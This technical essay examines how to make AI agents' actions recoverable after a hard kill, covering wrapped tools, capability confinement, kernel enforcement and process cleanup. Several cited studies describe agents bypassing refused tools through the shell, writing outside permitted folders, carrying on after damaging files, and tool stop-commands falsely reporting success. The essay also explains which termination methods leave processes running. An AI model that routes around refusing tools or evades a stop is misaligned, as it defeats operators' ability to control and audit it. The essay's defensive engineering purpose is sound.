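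Payments illustrate the reasoning. For any program P, we can write a new program that first simulates P and then sends a payment. The new program pays if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether a program will pay could therefore also determine whether any program will finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Rice's theorem still allows a harness to avoid missing any payments by flagging every script it is unsure about. But it would then flag nearly every complicated script with network access, and a warning that common is too uninformative to support a ledger entry or an undo procedure. Effects also often depend on data that nobody has seen yet. A script that emails every customer whose record failed to copy may send no emails or a thousand, and inspecting the script beforehand won't reveal the number.

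The harness could instead record each command as it runs, but the log would not show what the commands did. An entry such as `python migrate.py` does not even identify the program that ran, because the agent may have edited the file since. The logged command is also not always the one that ran, because several pieces of software handle it between the model and the program, and some may alter its quotation marks or split its arguments differently. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compared the command that an agent sent with the one that arrived at each stage. A record kept at the wrapper alone detected none of the 48 losses that arose at the interface to the new process.

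*AgentTrust* wraps the shell and screens each call before execution, including for dangerous commands hidden behind encodings and substitutions. This can stop a reckless deletion. But its design requires side effects to be observable as structured actions, and a script's individual steps do not reach it in that form, so *AgentTrust* treats operating-system isolation as a complementary layer.

### One click in a browser

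A browser gives an agent similar freedom over web services without requiring it to write code. The agent calls the browser tool with instructions such as "click at this point" or "type this text". For a click, the wrapper receives a pair of coordinates, but the effect depends on the page and the server behind it. One click may open the next page of search results, and another with identical arguments may place an order or close an account. Button labels don't reliably show what a click will do, because "Continue" can be the last step of a purchase.

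The devices from the first view mostly don't work here. Web forms made for people rarely have a field for an idempotency key. The wrapper can write "clicked" in the ledger, but a new agent has to look through the account's order history, as a person would, to find out what the click did. Killing the browser does not cancel an order that the server has already received.

The environment has a limited advantage over the tool in this case. A network gateway can record every request that leaves the browser, including those that scripts on the page send without the agent's instruction, and it can hold a request back. But it may be unable to tell an order from a search. If the gateway can't decrypt the connection, it can observe only the address and the amount of data.

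### What the layer underneath has to provide

Computer security reached a similar conclusion half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, set out how to prevent a malicious user from reaching other people's data. The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

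- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware checked that each program stayed within its own area of memory, but the machine suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could be counted as the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

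A crash-safe tool wrapper may well be small enough to test. But if the agent also has a shell, it can act without invoking the wrapper, and if the shell can write to the wrapper's files, the wrapper is not tamper-proof either. Anderson's study made the same distinction between fixed tools and general programming. It considered a secure query system feasible on existing machines as long as users could only issue query commands, not write programs. Once users could run arbitrary programs, whatever controlled the execution of those programs had to provide the defence.

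The analogy has limits. Anderson's panel worried about users who attack the system, while an agent can delete a ledger through a careless cleanup command, which is easier to prevent than an attack. A reference monitor also decides only whether a program may take an action. It could permit the edits to both servers in the migration, and a kill could still occur between them. The three requirements therefore help an engineer decide where to put the guarantee, but not how to recover. The environment may also fail to meet all three. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the system Anderson's panel thought too large, although any one machine runs only part of it. This is a reason to prefer a virtual machine or a separate gateway as the boundary.

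Flatt and Findler's kill-safe queue relies on support from the run-time system, even though programmers can write the queue themselves. In that system, a controller called a custodian owns every thread, network connection and window that a program opens, and shutting down the custodian stops them all. Custodians came from Flatt and Findler's earlier work. For kill-safety, they added a way for a surviving thread to lend its custodian to the thread that manages the queue, so the manager can keep running while any user of the queue survives. Once the system has shut down all the users' custodians, the manager stops too, so no program can use it to escape termination.

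The programming language must also prevent threads from changing the queue except through the queue's own operations. Flatt and Findler give an example of how arbitrary code could get past this protection. In one version of the queue, a user could supply a function for choosing an item, and the manager ran the function itself. A function that suspended the current thread would then freeze the queue for everyone. They solved this by running the function in a separate thread under the user's custodian, so that it could harm only that user.

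They had also considered letting programs run short sections that a kill could not interrupt, but gave this up because they found no workable definition of "short", and a program that could postpone its own termination might do so forever. The same objection applies to letting an agent's script finish before killing it.

For agents, the result supports a conditional version of the first view. A tool can be kill-safe if the layer below it can stop everything the agent has started and prevent the agent's code from reaching the tool's target by another route, but an ordinary shell can't do either.

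### Enforcement in the operating system

In *ActPlane* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues argue for enforcing rules below the tools. One such rule is "run the tests before committing" (saving a new version of the code with Git). A check on tool calls misses a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, so ActPlane puts its checks in the Linux kernel. It labels the agent's process, and each process that the agent starts inherits the label, as does each file that those processes write. When a script tries to commit, the kernel can trace the attempt to the agent and check whether the tests have passed since the last edit.

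Zheng and colleagues tested this with 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, an agent generated two sequences of actions that complied and three that broke it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations. Three systems that work at the level of prompts or tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those that went through harmless-looking files. ActPlane's checks slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

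This is good evidence for the claim about coverage, since the systems differed mainly on indirect violations. It does not show how often agents take indirect routes, because the test deliberately included them.

A second test of ActPlane also shows what the operating system can't observe. In 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the remaining 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which are outside its scope. Others involved changes inside a service, such as an upload or a database edit. The migration would have the same problem, because the kernel on the agent's machine can detect the script's connection to the database but not which of the 1,000 records the database has stored. *ClawLess* acknowledges a related gap between the rules people want to enforce and the low-level calls an operating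 system handles.

Zheng and colleagues did not test kills either. ActPlane can respond to a violation with a hard kill, which ends the offending process after the forbidden operation. If that operation is the tenth step of a script, the effects of the first nine remain. To be kill-safe, the environment must also hold changes back or restore an earlier state, for example with a filesystem that stages an agent's edits.

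### Guarding only the effects that matter

Defenders of wrapped tools reasonably reply that most of a script's effects, such as a half-finished test run or a stray temporary file, are unimportant. They argue that if the tools guard the few effects that matter, such as payments, emails and changes to live systems, the rest can happen in the shell.

Tool design can help prevent duplicate effects. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared ordinary tool interfaces with ones that give each effect an identity and state whether it is safe to repeat. When a response went missing after a valid call, these additions reduced duplicate effects by 57 percentage points. In a smaller test with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe commits, and the better ones produced none.

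This division of labour would work well in the migration. The script copies the records, and the agent uses wrapped tools for the switch and the emails. A kill during the copying leaves 600 rows in a table that no application uses yet. Once the operator has made sure that the old script is dead, the new agent can delete the rows and start again.

But the plan works only if someone lists the important effects before the task begins. The tools must be the only way to produce those effects, so the script must have no password or network route to the mail service or the application's settings. The agent's code must also be unable to alter the tools or their ledger. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how an add-on could replace a trusted tool, for instance by changing the list of folders where the system looks for programs. The agent would then run the replacement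 when it tried to call the original. The paper proposes a fixed register of tools, and narrow interfaces for file writes, network access and credentials in place of unrestricted commands.

A wrapper can't impose these conditions on code that runs outside it. An operating system, a gateway or the service at the other end has to do that. In the reply, the recovery logic therefore stays in the tools, and the environment prevents code from bypassing them. Passwords are the hardest part because the script needs one to copy the customer records, and the same password may let it change the setting that switches the application over unless someone has restricted it.

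## Third view: let the agent write code but give that code no direct authority

On a third view, the migration script should have had, instead of a database password, a function such as `copyRecord` that copies one customer's record and does nothing else.

On this view, wrappers fail because the agent's code has direct authority, which means access to files, networks or credentials that it can use without going through a tool. Security researchers often call this ambient authority. A program without it can perform any calculation but can change only its own memory. If the program can affect anything else only through wrapped tools, the tools' guarantee holds for whatever program the model writes. Supporters can agree that wrappers don't protect an agent with an ordinary shell, but they hold that an agent can write and run code without a shell's access.

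Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the harness does not have to predict what a script will do. When the script calls the payment tool, the wrapper receives the recipient and amount, records the payment, and sends it. A network gateway gets much less information. In *Code Mode*, a post about a system that the Internet company Cloudflare built for agents, Varda and Pai argue that a supervising program that filters network traffic may be unable to tell which requests are legitimate, and that the model has to guess which ones the filter will block. A function with a name and defined arguments avoids both problems.

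### How the confinement works

The idea is much older than AI agents. In object-capability languages such as E, which appeared in 1997, a piece of code can use only the objects that it created or that other code passed to it. Holding a reference to an object is the permission to use it. Cloudflare's Code Mode follows the same pattern, and with one addition for kills, the mechanism has four steps:

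1. The harness starts an isolated interpreter for the script. Cloudflare uses an isolate, a small separate JavaScript environment that starts in milliseconds, and throws it away after running the code. The functions that normally open network connections produce errors.
2. The harness passes the tools in as objects. On most platforms, a program gets general network access and a key for each service. Here, the script gets an object that represents one service and offers only that service's operations.
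3. When the script calls an operation, the call goes to a supervisor outside the interpreter. The supervisor holds the access token, adds it to the request and sends the request on. The script never has the token, so it can't leak it or use it elsewhere.
4. When an operator kills the agent, the supervisor stops accepting calls from that script, and the system destroys the interpreter.

The fourth step is the addition, and it matters because a call may leave the interpreter just before the interpreter dies. If the supervisor accepted that call after a new agent had started work, the old script would still be changing things. Object-capability programmers prevent this by giving out a forwarding object that its owner can switch off. Switching it off does not recall a request that the supervisor has already sent to an outside service, so the harness still needs the ledger and status query for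 that request.

The supervisor in the third step acts as a credential broker. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends a broker that supplies short-lived tokens on demand, instead of storing long-lived keys where the agent's programs can read them. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. For kill-safety, however, who holds the token matters more than how long it lasts. A script with network access and a five-minute token can call the payment service directly for five minutes, and none of those payments will appear in the ledger. The broker therefore has to add the credential after the call has left the interpreter.

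### The migration again

The agent could write its migration script for a confined interpreter that provides a wrapped function for each kind of step. The script can then run without the model taking a turn between calls. At a tenth of a second per call, the 2,001 calls take less than four minutes, compared with more than two hours when the model requests each one separately. The agent therefore has less reason to avoid the tools to save time.

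If the operator kills the agent after 600 records, the ledger lists 600 copies and perhaps one open entry. The loop counter is lost when the interpreter stops, but recovery doesn't need it. No progress file can be inconsistent with the ledger, and the script had no way to delete the ledger or the backup. If the interpreter kept running after the kill, the supervisor would reject its calls, so it couldn't send the emails.

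A script can still stop partway through a change, even if each call it makes is safe. If it calls `setTable` once for each server, killing it between the two calls splits the servers as before, although the ledger now records the split accurately. A single function that changes a setting shared by both servers would avoid the split, but the tool's designer would have to foresee the need for it.

### Finishing or undoing half a script

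One way to finish the script is to run it again and skip the calls it has already completed. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a runtime that does this when a script needs a user's approval. The runtime stores the script and a numbered log of its calls outside the interpreter. It marks each call as "executing" before passing it to the tool, and as "applied" after recording the result. If the sixth call needs approval, the runtime stops the script. Once the user approves, the runtime starts the script from the beginning, and the first five calls return their stored results instead of running again.

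The same method could help after a kill because a stored script, unlike a restarted model, can produce the same requests again. When it runs again, the script has to make the same calls in the same order with the same arguments, or Cloudflare's runtime ends the run with an error. A script that uses the current time or a random number therefore has to record the value on its first run. Parallel calls can also arrive in a different order the second time.

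However, Cloudflare does not use replay to recover from crashes. If the host stops partway through a script, the run can stay marked as "running" until a maintenance routine marks it as an error and releases its resources. The log survives, so an engineer could use it to build recovery, but a call still marked "executing" may or may not have taken effect. Replay is also the wrong response if the operator killed the agent because the script was wrong.

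A second method saves the interpreter's memory. Monty is a small Python interpreter that the software company Pydantic is building for code written by AI. According to its documentation on Mintlify, it can save a script's state, including its variables, when the script calls an outside function, and resume from there later. But if the last saved state dates from the third call and the script crashed after the fifth, the resumed script will make the fourth and fifth calls again, and the wrappers have to recognise them as repeats.

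Cloudflare's runtime can also undo a script's changes instead of finishing the script. To support this, a tool's author can supply a `revert` function for each operation. For example, Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* shows a `createNote` function that stores a note under a new identifier and a `revert` function that deletes that note. A rollback runs the `revert` functions in reverse order, skipping operations that have none and continuing if one fails. The runtime labels a script as rolled back if it reversed at least one call, so a script with that label may have left four of its five changes in place. Cloudflare therefore describes rollback as compensation, not the isolation that a database transaction provides.

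### Built mostly for cost and security

Developers built these systems mainly to improve how agents use tools, and hard kills were a lesser concern. Varda and Pai found that agents handle more tools, and more complex ones, when they write code against a programming interface than when they make separate tool calls. Code can also pass one tool's output directly to the next, without sending it through the model and paying for the extra text. Keeping keys away from the model was a further benefit. Cloudflare (2026) has since turned Code Mode on by default in its portals, which connect agents to many tools at once. Its approval runtime comes closest to kill-safety, since it keeps a durable log and can rerun a script without repeating finished calls. But Cloudflare has labelled Code Mode experimental and advised caution in production.

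Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* makes a similar case for letting agents write code, on the grounds that it saves money and time. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Descriptions of thousands of tools use many tokens, the units in which text is measured. In Anthropic's example, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce, a sales system. Writing code and loading only the tool descriptions it needs reduces the agent's token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

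Anthropic's design doesn't by itself remove the code's direct authority. Anthropic says operators need to run the code in a secure sandbox, and it counts lasting files as a benefit because they let an agent save intermediate results and resume later. These files help with long tasks, but like the migration's progress file, they can fall behind what has actually happened. A new agent would have to check such a file against the ledger before relying on it.

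Object-capability languages and Monty are mainly security designs. E, one such language, was meant to let programs that don't trust one another work together. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, scripts have no ambient access to the host machine and can reach files and networks only through functions and folders that the developer supplies. Monty is also meant to start faster than a container. Pydantic describes it as experimental and not yet ready for general use.

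### STRATUS and the command that must have an undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services, mostly through `kubectl`, the command-line tool for Kubernetes. Code Mode lets a model write loops and combine calls freely, but STRATUS permits only one simple command at a time. It rejects loops, pipes, command substitution, shell functions and interactive sessions. Chen and colleagues reason that nobody can verify every possible shell expression, while individual `kubectl` commands are easy to check. The rules also block commands that would leave the system hanging, which made up 10.5% of the commands with GPT-4o.

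STRATUS also requires every action to have an undo. It either rejects a destructive action that can't be reversed or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, it handles a request to delete a file by moving the file to a backup volume. Before each change, it saves the old state of the affected resource on a stack. Kubernetes makes this practical because operators specify the state they want and Kubernetes works towards it, so STRATUS can undo a change by resubmitting the old state.

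A repair runs as a transaction of at most 20 commands, and only one agent may make changes at a time. STRATUS measures the severity of the cloud's problems before and after the transaction with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

If the final severity is no higher than at the start, the repair is kept. Otherwise an undo agent works back through the stack. By induction, no completed transaction leaves the cloud worse than STRATUS found it, provided the undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems.

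This guarantee applies between transactions, but a kill can happen during one. In one example, a repair shuts down every copy of a service, installs a faulty version and starts three copies again. Severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. If someone kills STRATUS after the shutdown, the service stays down until something else reads the stack and reverses the change. The stack would also have to survive the kill. Chen and colleagues injected faults into the cloud rather than into STRATUS, so their results cover failed repairs but not interrupted ones.

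They tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, it fixed 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab, where the best competing agent fixed 6. In ITBench it fixed 9 of 18, compared with a 9.2% success rate for that benchmark's own agent. They also switched off parts of the system:

| Version, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
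| No retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |

Undo made a large difference in AIOpsLab and none in ITBench. Chen and colleagues explain that in eight ITBench problems, restarting the affected containers cleared the fault, so the agent rarely needed to reverse anything. The evidence for undo therefore comes from six extra successes among 13 problems. The AIOpsLab score also depended on the model's randomness setting and fell to between 33% and 56% at other values. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, notes that evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from software repositories and test systems, not production use.

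Requiring an undo can also prevent useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that blocks any tool call it can't find a good enough way to reverse. The researchers tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models scored better on airline bookings, possibly because they made fewer damaging mistakes, while the two strongest models lost more than 0.2 points out of 1 in the shop. These scores don't directly measure prevented harm, so the filter may have been worthwhile in some cases where they fell. But customers often want something irreversible, and an agent that refuses can't finish the job.

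### A broad tool is as general as a shell

Whether the third view works depends on what the tools accept. Suppose the confined script gets a single database tool, `run_sql`, which accepts any SQL statement. The script has no password or network access, and every call goes through the wrapper, but it can still change or delete anything the tool's account can. In PostgreSQL, an account with enough privileges can even run an operating-system command from an SQL statement.

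The database normally completes or discards a single statement as a whole, even after a kill. Deciding whether to repeat the statement is harder. A wrapper that accepts any SQL can't always tell whether a statement is idempotent, because statements can call stored functions and trigger further changes. A wrapper around `python migrate.py` has the same problem.

A tool that sends any web request is just as general. In a later post, also called *Code Mode*, Carey describes how Cloudflare gives agents access to its own services. The agent gets one tool for searching a list of more than 2,500 operations and another, `execute`, for running code that can send a request to any of them. The two tools take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for a separate tool for each operation. The interpreter is properly isolated, but a script inside it can change firewall rules or website addresses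 within the limits of the user's permissions. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns that code execution does not replace authorization, and tells developers to check permissions and approvals before each request takes effect.

Permissions limit how much damage a script can do, but they don't help the harness recover from a kill. For recovery, the wrapper must be able to determine from a call's name and arguments what to record, whether repeating the call is harmless, and how to check or reverse the result. It can do this for `copyRecord` but not for `run_sql`. Narrow tools don't have to fill the model's prompt, because Cloudflare's newer runtime lets scripts search for individual operations and load their descriptions as needed. A service's published list of operations may give their names and arguments, but a person still has to write a recovery procedure for each one that matters.

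Narrow tools also don't replace isolation. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), agents configured computer networks through interfaces at different levels of abstraction. Agents succeeded more often with higher-level interfaces but caused collateral damage just as often. The separation between customers in the underlying network limited the extent of that damage. This was a pilot with 4 to 20 runs per level, too few to be conclusive.

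### Work that needs a whole computer

Many common tasks cannot run inside a small interpreter. Installing a software package requires network access and files that persist, and often runs scripts supplied by the package's author. Building a large program requires running compilers and other separate programs. Graphical programs need a screen, a mouse and an operating system. Cloudflare's interpreter offers standard JavaScript without the functions that server programs use to access files and start processes. Pydantic lists only a handful of Python's standard modules for Monty, and support for regular expressions, dates and JSON is still to come.

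Developers can add missing capabilities, but each addition may restore direct authority. For example, Cloudflare lets an operator give scripts direct network access. The runtime then no longer intercepts those network requests as tool calls, and the script itself has to mark any that must not be repeated during a replay. Similarly, a tool called `run_build` that accepts any command would give the code the same authority as a shell.

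This trade-off is acceptable when all of a task's effects go through a few services with well-defined operations. Updating customer records, reconciling invoices, scheduling meetings and moving data between business systems often qualify. So does analysis that reads a lot but writes only a report. In these cases the agent works as fast as a script, and the harness keeps a complete ledger. For software development, system administration and websites without an API, the restriction removes too much of what the agent needs.

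Some tasks can be split. For example, a coding agent could build and test a program in a disposable container that holds no credentials, then publish the result through a narrow wrapped tool. A kill during the build would lose only the build, as long as any network access for downloading packages did not also let the code change anything outside the container. The container would still need the enforced boundary described in the second view.

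## Do agents leave the wrapped tools, and does a stop end what they started?

Researchers have found, mostly in tests of coding agents, that agents with a shell do not reliably use the wrapped tools for important changes, and that killing an agent does not reliably end everything it started. If agents nearly always used the wrapped tools, an operator might reasonably accept the remaining risk. And if a kill reliably ended everything the agent had started, recovery could begin from a state that had stopped changing.

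### What users report

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of a way to cause harm, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 products, led by Claude Code with 97 and Codex with 61. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They used the reports to guide the design of YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

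The researchers read 100 of the 290 reports to develop a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which let them check their own labels for the first 100 and gave them a first draft for the rest. They reviewed the agent's output by hand and refined the label definitions as they went.

In 77 reports, rules applied only to the agent's built-in tools and did not restrict shell commands. A rule that stops the file tool from deleting a folder, for example, does not stop a shell command from deleting it. Many products therefore compare each shell command with a list of patterns, and some ship with more than a hundred patterns. In 52 reports, such a filter missed what a command would do, either because a command that was not on the list had the forbidden effect or because a permitted command could do more than its name suggested.

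Sandboxes were involved in 41 reports. Some were too strict for ordinary work such as running tests, while others left valuable files exposed inside the sandbox. When a sandbox blocks a command, some products offer to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to switch the protection off.

Zhong and colleagues recorded the consequences of the 207 incidents and demonstrations. Among those with known recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable, with a total loss of data in 23% and a partial loss, such as work the user had not yet saved in Git, in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A new agent that tried to recover from such a run by reading the old agent's messages would find no hint of the damage.

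These figures can't show how often agents leave their tools, because coding agents have millions of users and nobody knows how many runs lie behind the 290 reports. People are also more likely to report a lost home folder than a lost temporary file, which probably raises the share of reports that involve permanent damage. The reports describe what agents did while they were running, not what happened when they were killed, so the 40% doesn't estimate how often a kill would leave something beyond repair. The reports are good evidence only that agents do bypass their tools through the shell in practice, and that doing so can cause serious damage.

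### After a tool refuses

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run took place in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In scripted runs, a fixed series of tool calls replaced the model, so the result depended only on what the harness allowed. In real-model runs, all three products used the same model, which decided what to do, and the researchers ran each combination of product and settings five times. They judged the outcome from the state of the container, not from what the tools reported.

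One test required writing a file outside the agent's working folder. In scripted runs with the most permissive settings, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write there, but the file tools in Codex CLI and Claude Code did not. The shell could write there in all three products. In all five real-model runs with Gemini CLI, the agent wrote the file through its shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Under stricter settings, Codex CLI protected the location with an operating-system sandbox, and Claude Code asked the user for approval.

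The model may have been working around an error, which is what developers want when a tool fails for a trivial reason. But a crash-safe wrapper can return the same kind of error, for example when it refuses to send a payment because it can't write to its ledger. If the agent then pays through the shell, the ledger can't record the payment.

A second test involved a web page on an internal machine. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but in scripted runs the shell could reach the machine in all three products. When the model decided what to do, Codex CLI's agent reached the machine in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's never tried. Codex CLI has no web tool, so the model used the shell. Since all three products ran the same model, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each product gives the model, such as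 instructions and tools, though they did not test these factors separately. The result gives some support to the first view's practical advice, because an agent with a suitable tool has less reason to go elsewhere. However, nothing in Claude Code's harness would have stopped its agent from reaching the machine if the model had chosen to try.

Five runs per combination are too few to measure a rate. Even when something happened in all five, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency extends down to 57%. The tests also cover only one model and particular versions of the products, all run without their interactive interface.

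### A wrapper that the agent may ignore

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) tested a recovery wrapper that relied on an idempotency key the model supplied with each operation. Their agents wrote Python code in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as shopping, email and payments. In a pilot, they had one locally run model, gpt-oss-20b, continue 17 runs from the point where a block of code had failed after making some of its changes.

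The model could still call the apps directly, and it sent 503 of its 823 write requests outside the wrapper. That count overstates the problem, because only 11 of the 503 succeeded, making up 14% of the 80 writes that took effect. In another version, where the wrapper only observed, 10% of the writes that took effect had bypassed it.

Trofimov and Novikov then had the system reject every direct call. In this setting, that ended the bypass, and after 14 of 16 rejections the model made the same call through the wrapper. But it did not make recovery safer. Five of the 17 recoveries included a harmful action before the change and seven after it, a difference too small to mean much in a pilot of this size. In the two additional cases, every write went through the wrapper, but the model gave repeated actions new keys or made changes that were wrong the first time.

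Stronger models may do better. Those in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* nearly always kept a key they had already used. But Trofimov and Novikov also cite tests of a system, Rubicon, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. So even if every route around the wrapper is closed, the harness still has to match each retry to its original request.

### Stopping one task

An operator can try to stop a single call, a background task or the whole agent, but something may keep running in each case. *Stop Means Stop* tested six open-source agent frameworks. Besides the late effects after timeouts, it found effects that occurred after a framework had reported a cancellation. This typically happened with tools that ran in separate threads, because a framework can stop waiting for such a thread without being able to stop the thread itself. One framework didn't allow a timeout on a tool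 that it couldn't interrupt, which at least avoids a false report. The tests used small fixed programs without a language model, so they show that the behaviour exists but not how often users encounter it.

Li and colleagues tested background commands. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its task list, but the process kept running. Its parent process had ended, so Linux reassigned it to the system's first process, which let it continue. Codex CLI stopped only the intended task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and its identifiers referred to a surrounding shell instead of the process doing the work. Each product behaved the same way in all five scripted runs.

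After a false report of success, a new agent may start a second copy of the work, as in the migration example. Codex CLI passed this test, but the result doesn't carry over to a hard kill of Codex itself, because Codex is the harness that sends the Ctrl-C and it can't send anything after SIGKILL.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* reports the problem with whole agents, which were running physics simulations on shared computers. At first, stop signals reached an agent but not its simulation, because the program managing the simulation ran in a separate session. After the developers changed the supervisor to signal the agent's whole process tree, they ran a test with 16 agents, and one agent's simulation was gone within 58 milliseconds of the event that triggered the kill. In a related test, they paused all the agents and their simulations, but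 a request that one agent had already sent to the model still completed.

Killing processes by name can also kill the wrong ones. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes two trials in which Claude Code accidentally ended its own session. It had run a shell command to find and kill a program by name. The researchers had started Claude Code with the task description on its command line, and the description mentioned that name, so the search also matched the agent. Neither an operator nor a machine failure had prompted the kill.

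A stopped agent can also leave instructions for later. Li and colleagues found that when they resumed a saved Claude Code session, a scheduled task was still there but the earlier permission settings were not. The task did not run during the 200 seconds they watched, so the test does not show that a restored task will run. An operator who resumes a session after a kill should still check for such tasks, particularly if the session was killed because of a bad plan.

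### What ends a whole family of processes

Linux has several ways to stop a process and everything it started. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares them for agents that try several solutions in parallel and need to end the unsuccessful attempts.

The simplest way to stop the processes a command started is to signal their process group. A shell usually puts the programs from one command into a group, and a single signal reaches every member. But the signal misses a program that has moved to another group or started its own session, a larger unit that can contain several groups. Background services routinely do this. A supervisor can instead trace which process started which, and signal all the agent's descendants. It may still miss processes that start after it has made its list, and those that Linux has reassigned to the system's first process, which no longer appear among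 the agent's descendants.

A control group avoids both problems. The kernel puts each new process in its parent's control group and keeps it there even if the parent dies. If the agent's code lacks permission to change control groups, it can't leave, and the operator can kill the whole group at once.

A process namespace gives a set of processes their own numbering, starting at one. When the first process ends, the kernel kills all the others in the namespace, so the operator only has to kill that one. Container software normally uses both control groups and namespaces. This is why, in the migration example, the background script could survive when the harness was killed but not when the container was destroyed.

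These mechanisms cover only processes that descend from the agent's own. If the agent's code can use a service outside the container, such as the host's task scheduler or the software that manages the containers, to run a program, the new process descends from that service instead. The operator has to deny the agent access to these services, or run them in the same virtual machine as the agent and destroy the whole machine to stop the agent's processes.

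| What the operator kills | What can survive on the way out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One process | Everything it started | None |
| A process group or session | Programs that moved to another group or session | None |
| A control group | Programs that an outside service started for the agent | Set-up in advance, usually with administrator rights |
| A process namespace | Programs that an outside service started for the agent | Administrator rights, and a first process that cleans up after the others |
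| A virtual machine | Work on other machines | Slower start, more memory, and the loss of anything stored only on that machine |

The containment has to be in place before the agent's code runs. Wang and Zheng warn that if a supervisor creates a control group and then moves a process into it, the process has a short time before the move in which it can start another process outside the group. They propose a new Linux system call that would create the containment and a separate view of the files in one step, but they had not yet implemented it.

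### Work that no local kill reaches

Suppose an agent rents a cloud server to process a large file and queues 40 jobs on a computing cluster. An operator then destroys the agent's virtual machine. The cloud server keeps running, and the company keeps paying for it. The queued jobs still start as the cluster becomes free, perhaps overnight, though no agent is left to read their results.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials doesn't cancel this work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that preventing a submitted request from taking effect requires coordinating with the service that carries it out. On the cluster, somebody has to cancel each job through the queue, so they need to know which jobs belong to the dead agent.

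*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes fixed clean-up rules for this situation: cancel outstanding tool calls, revoke the agent's tokens, close its sessions and write a final record. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a similar procedure for agent test environments. A controller outside the agent records the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules. At shutdown, the controller cancels the recorded work, and a separate program then checks for remaining processes, pending tasks and permissions.

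Like a wrapper's ledger, the record may have no entry for a server that a script rented without using a tool. Lu acknowledges that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

Stopping an agent can even start new work. In Lu's example, a program waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops. Engineers often build programs like this so that a backup takes over when a component fails. The controller has to disable the waiting program before it stops the agent, which it can do in a planned shutdown but not in a sudden crash.

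### Leases and their cost

Leases remove the need to send a cancellation to every machine. The cloud provider, or a program that the operator runs there, shuts down a server unless the harness keeps renewing its lease. After a kill, the renewals stop and the server is shut down when its lease runs out, even if it was never recorded in a ledger. This works only if every server the agent can rent comes with a lease, because a script that bypasses the wrapped tools may not request one. The agent's code also must not be able to renew the lease, or a surviving script could keep the server running indefinitely.

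A longer lease lets the server survive longer network failures, but it also lets orphaned work run longer after the agent is killed. If the harness renews the lease at intervals of h, and each renewal resets it to length L, the server keeps running for between L − h and L after the kill, depending on when the last renewal happened. The harness can lose contact for up to L − h without risking the server. With a one-hour lease renewed every ten minutes, orphaned work continues for 50 to 60 minutes. A five-minute lease renewed every minute cuts this to between four and five minutes, but a network failure of slightly more than four minutes can then shut down a server that is doing useful work.

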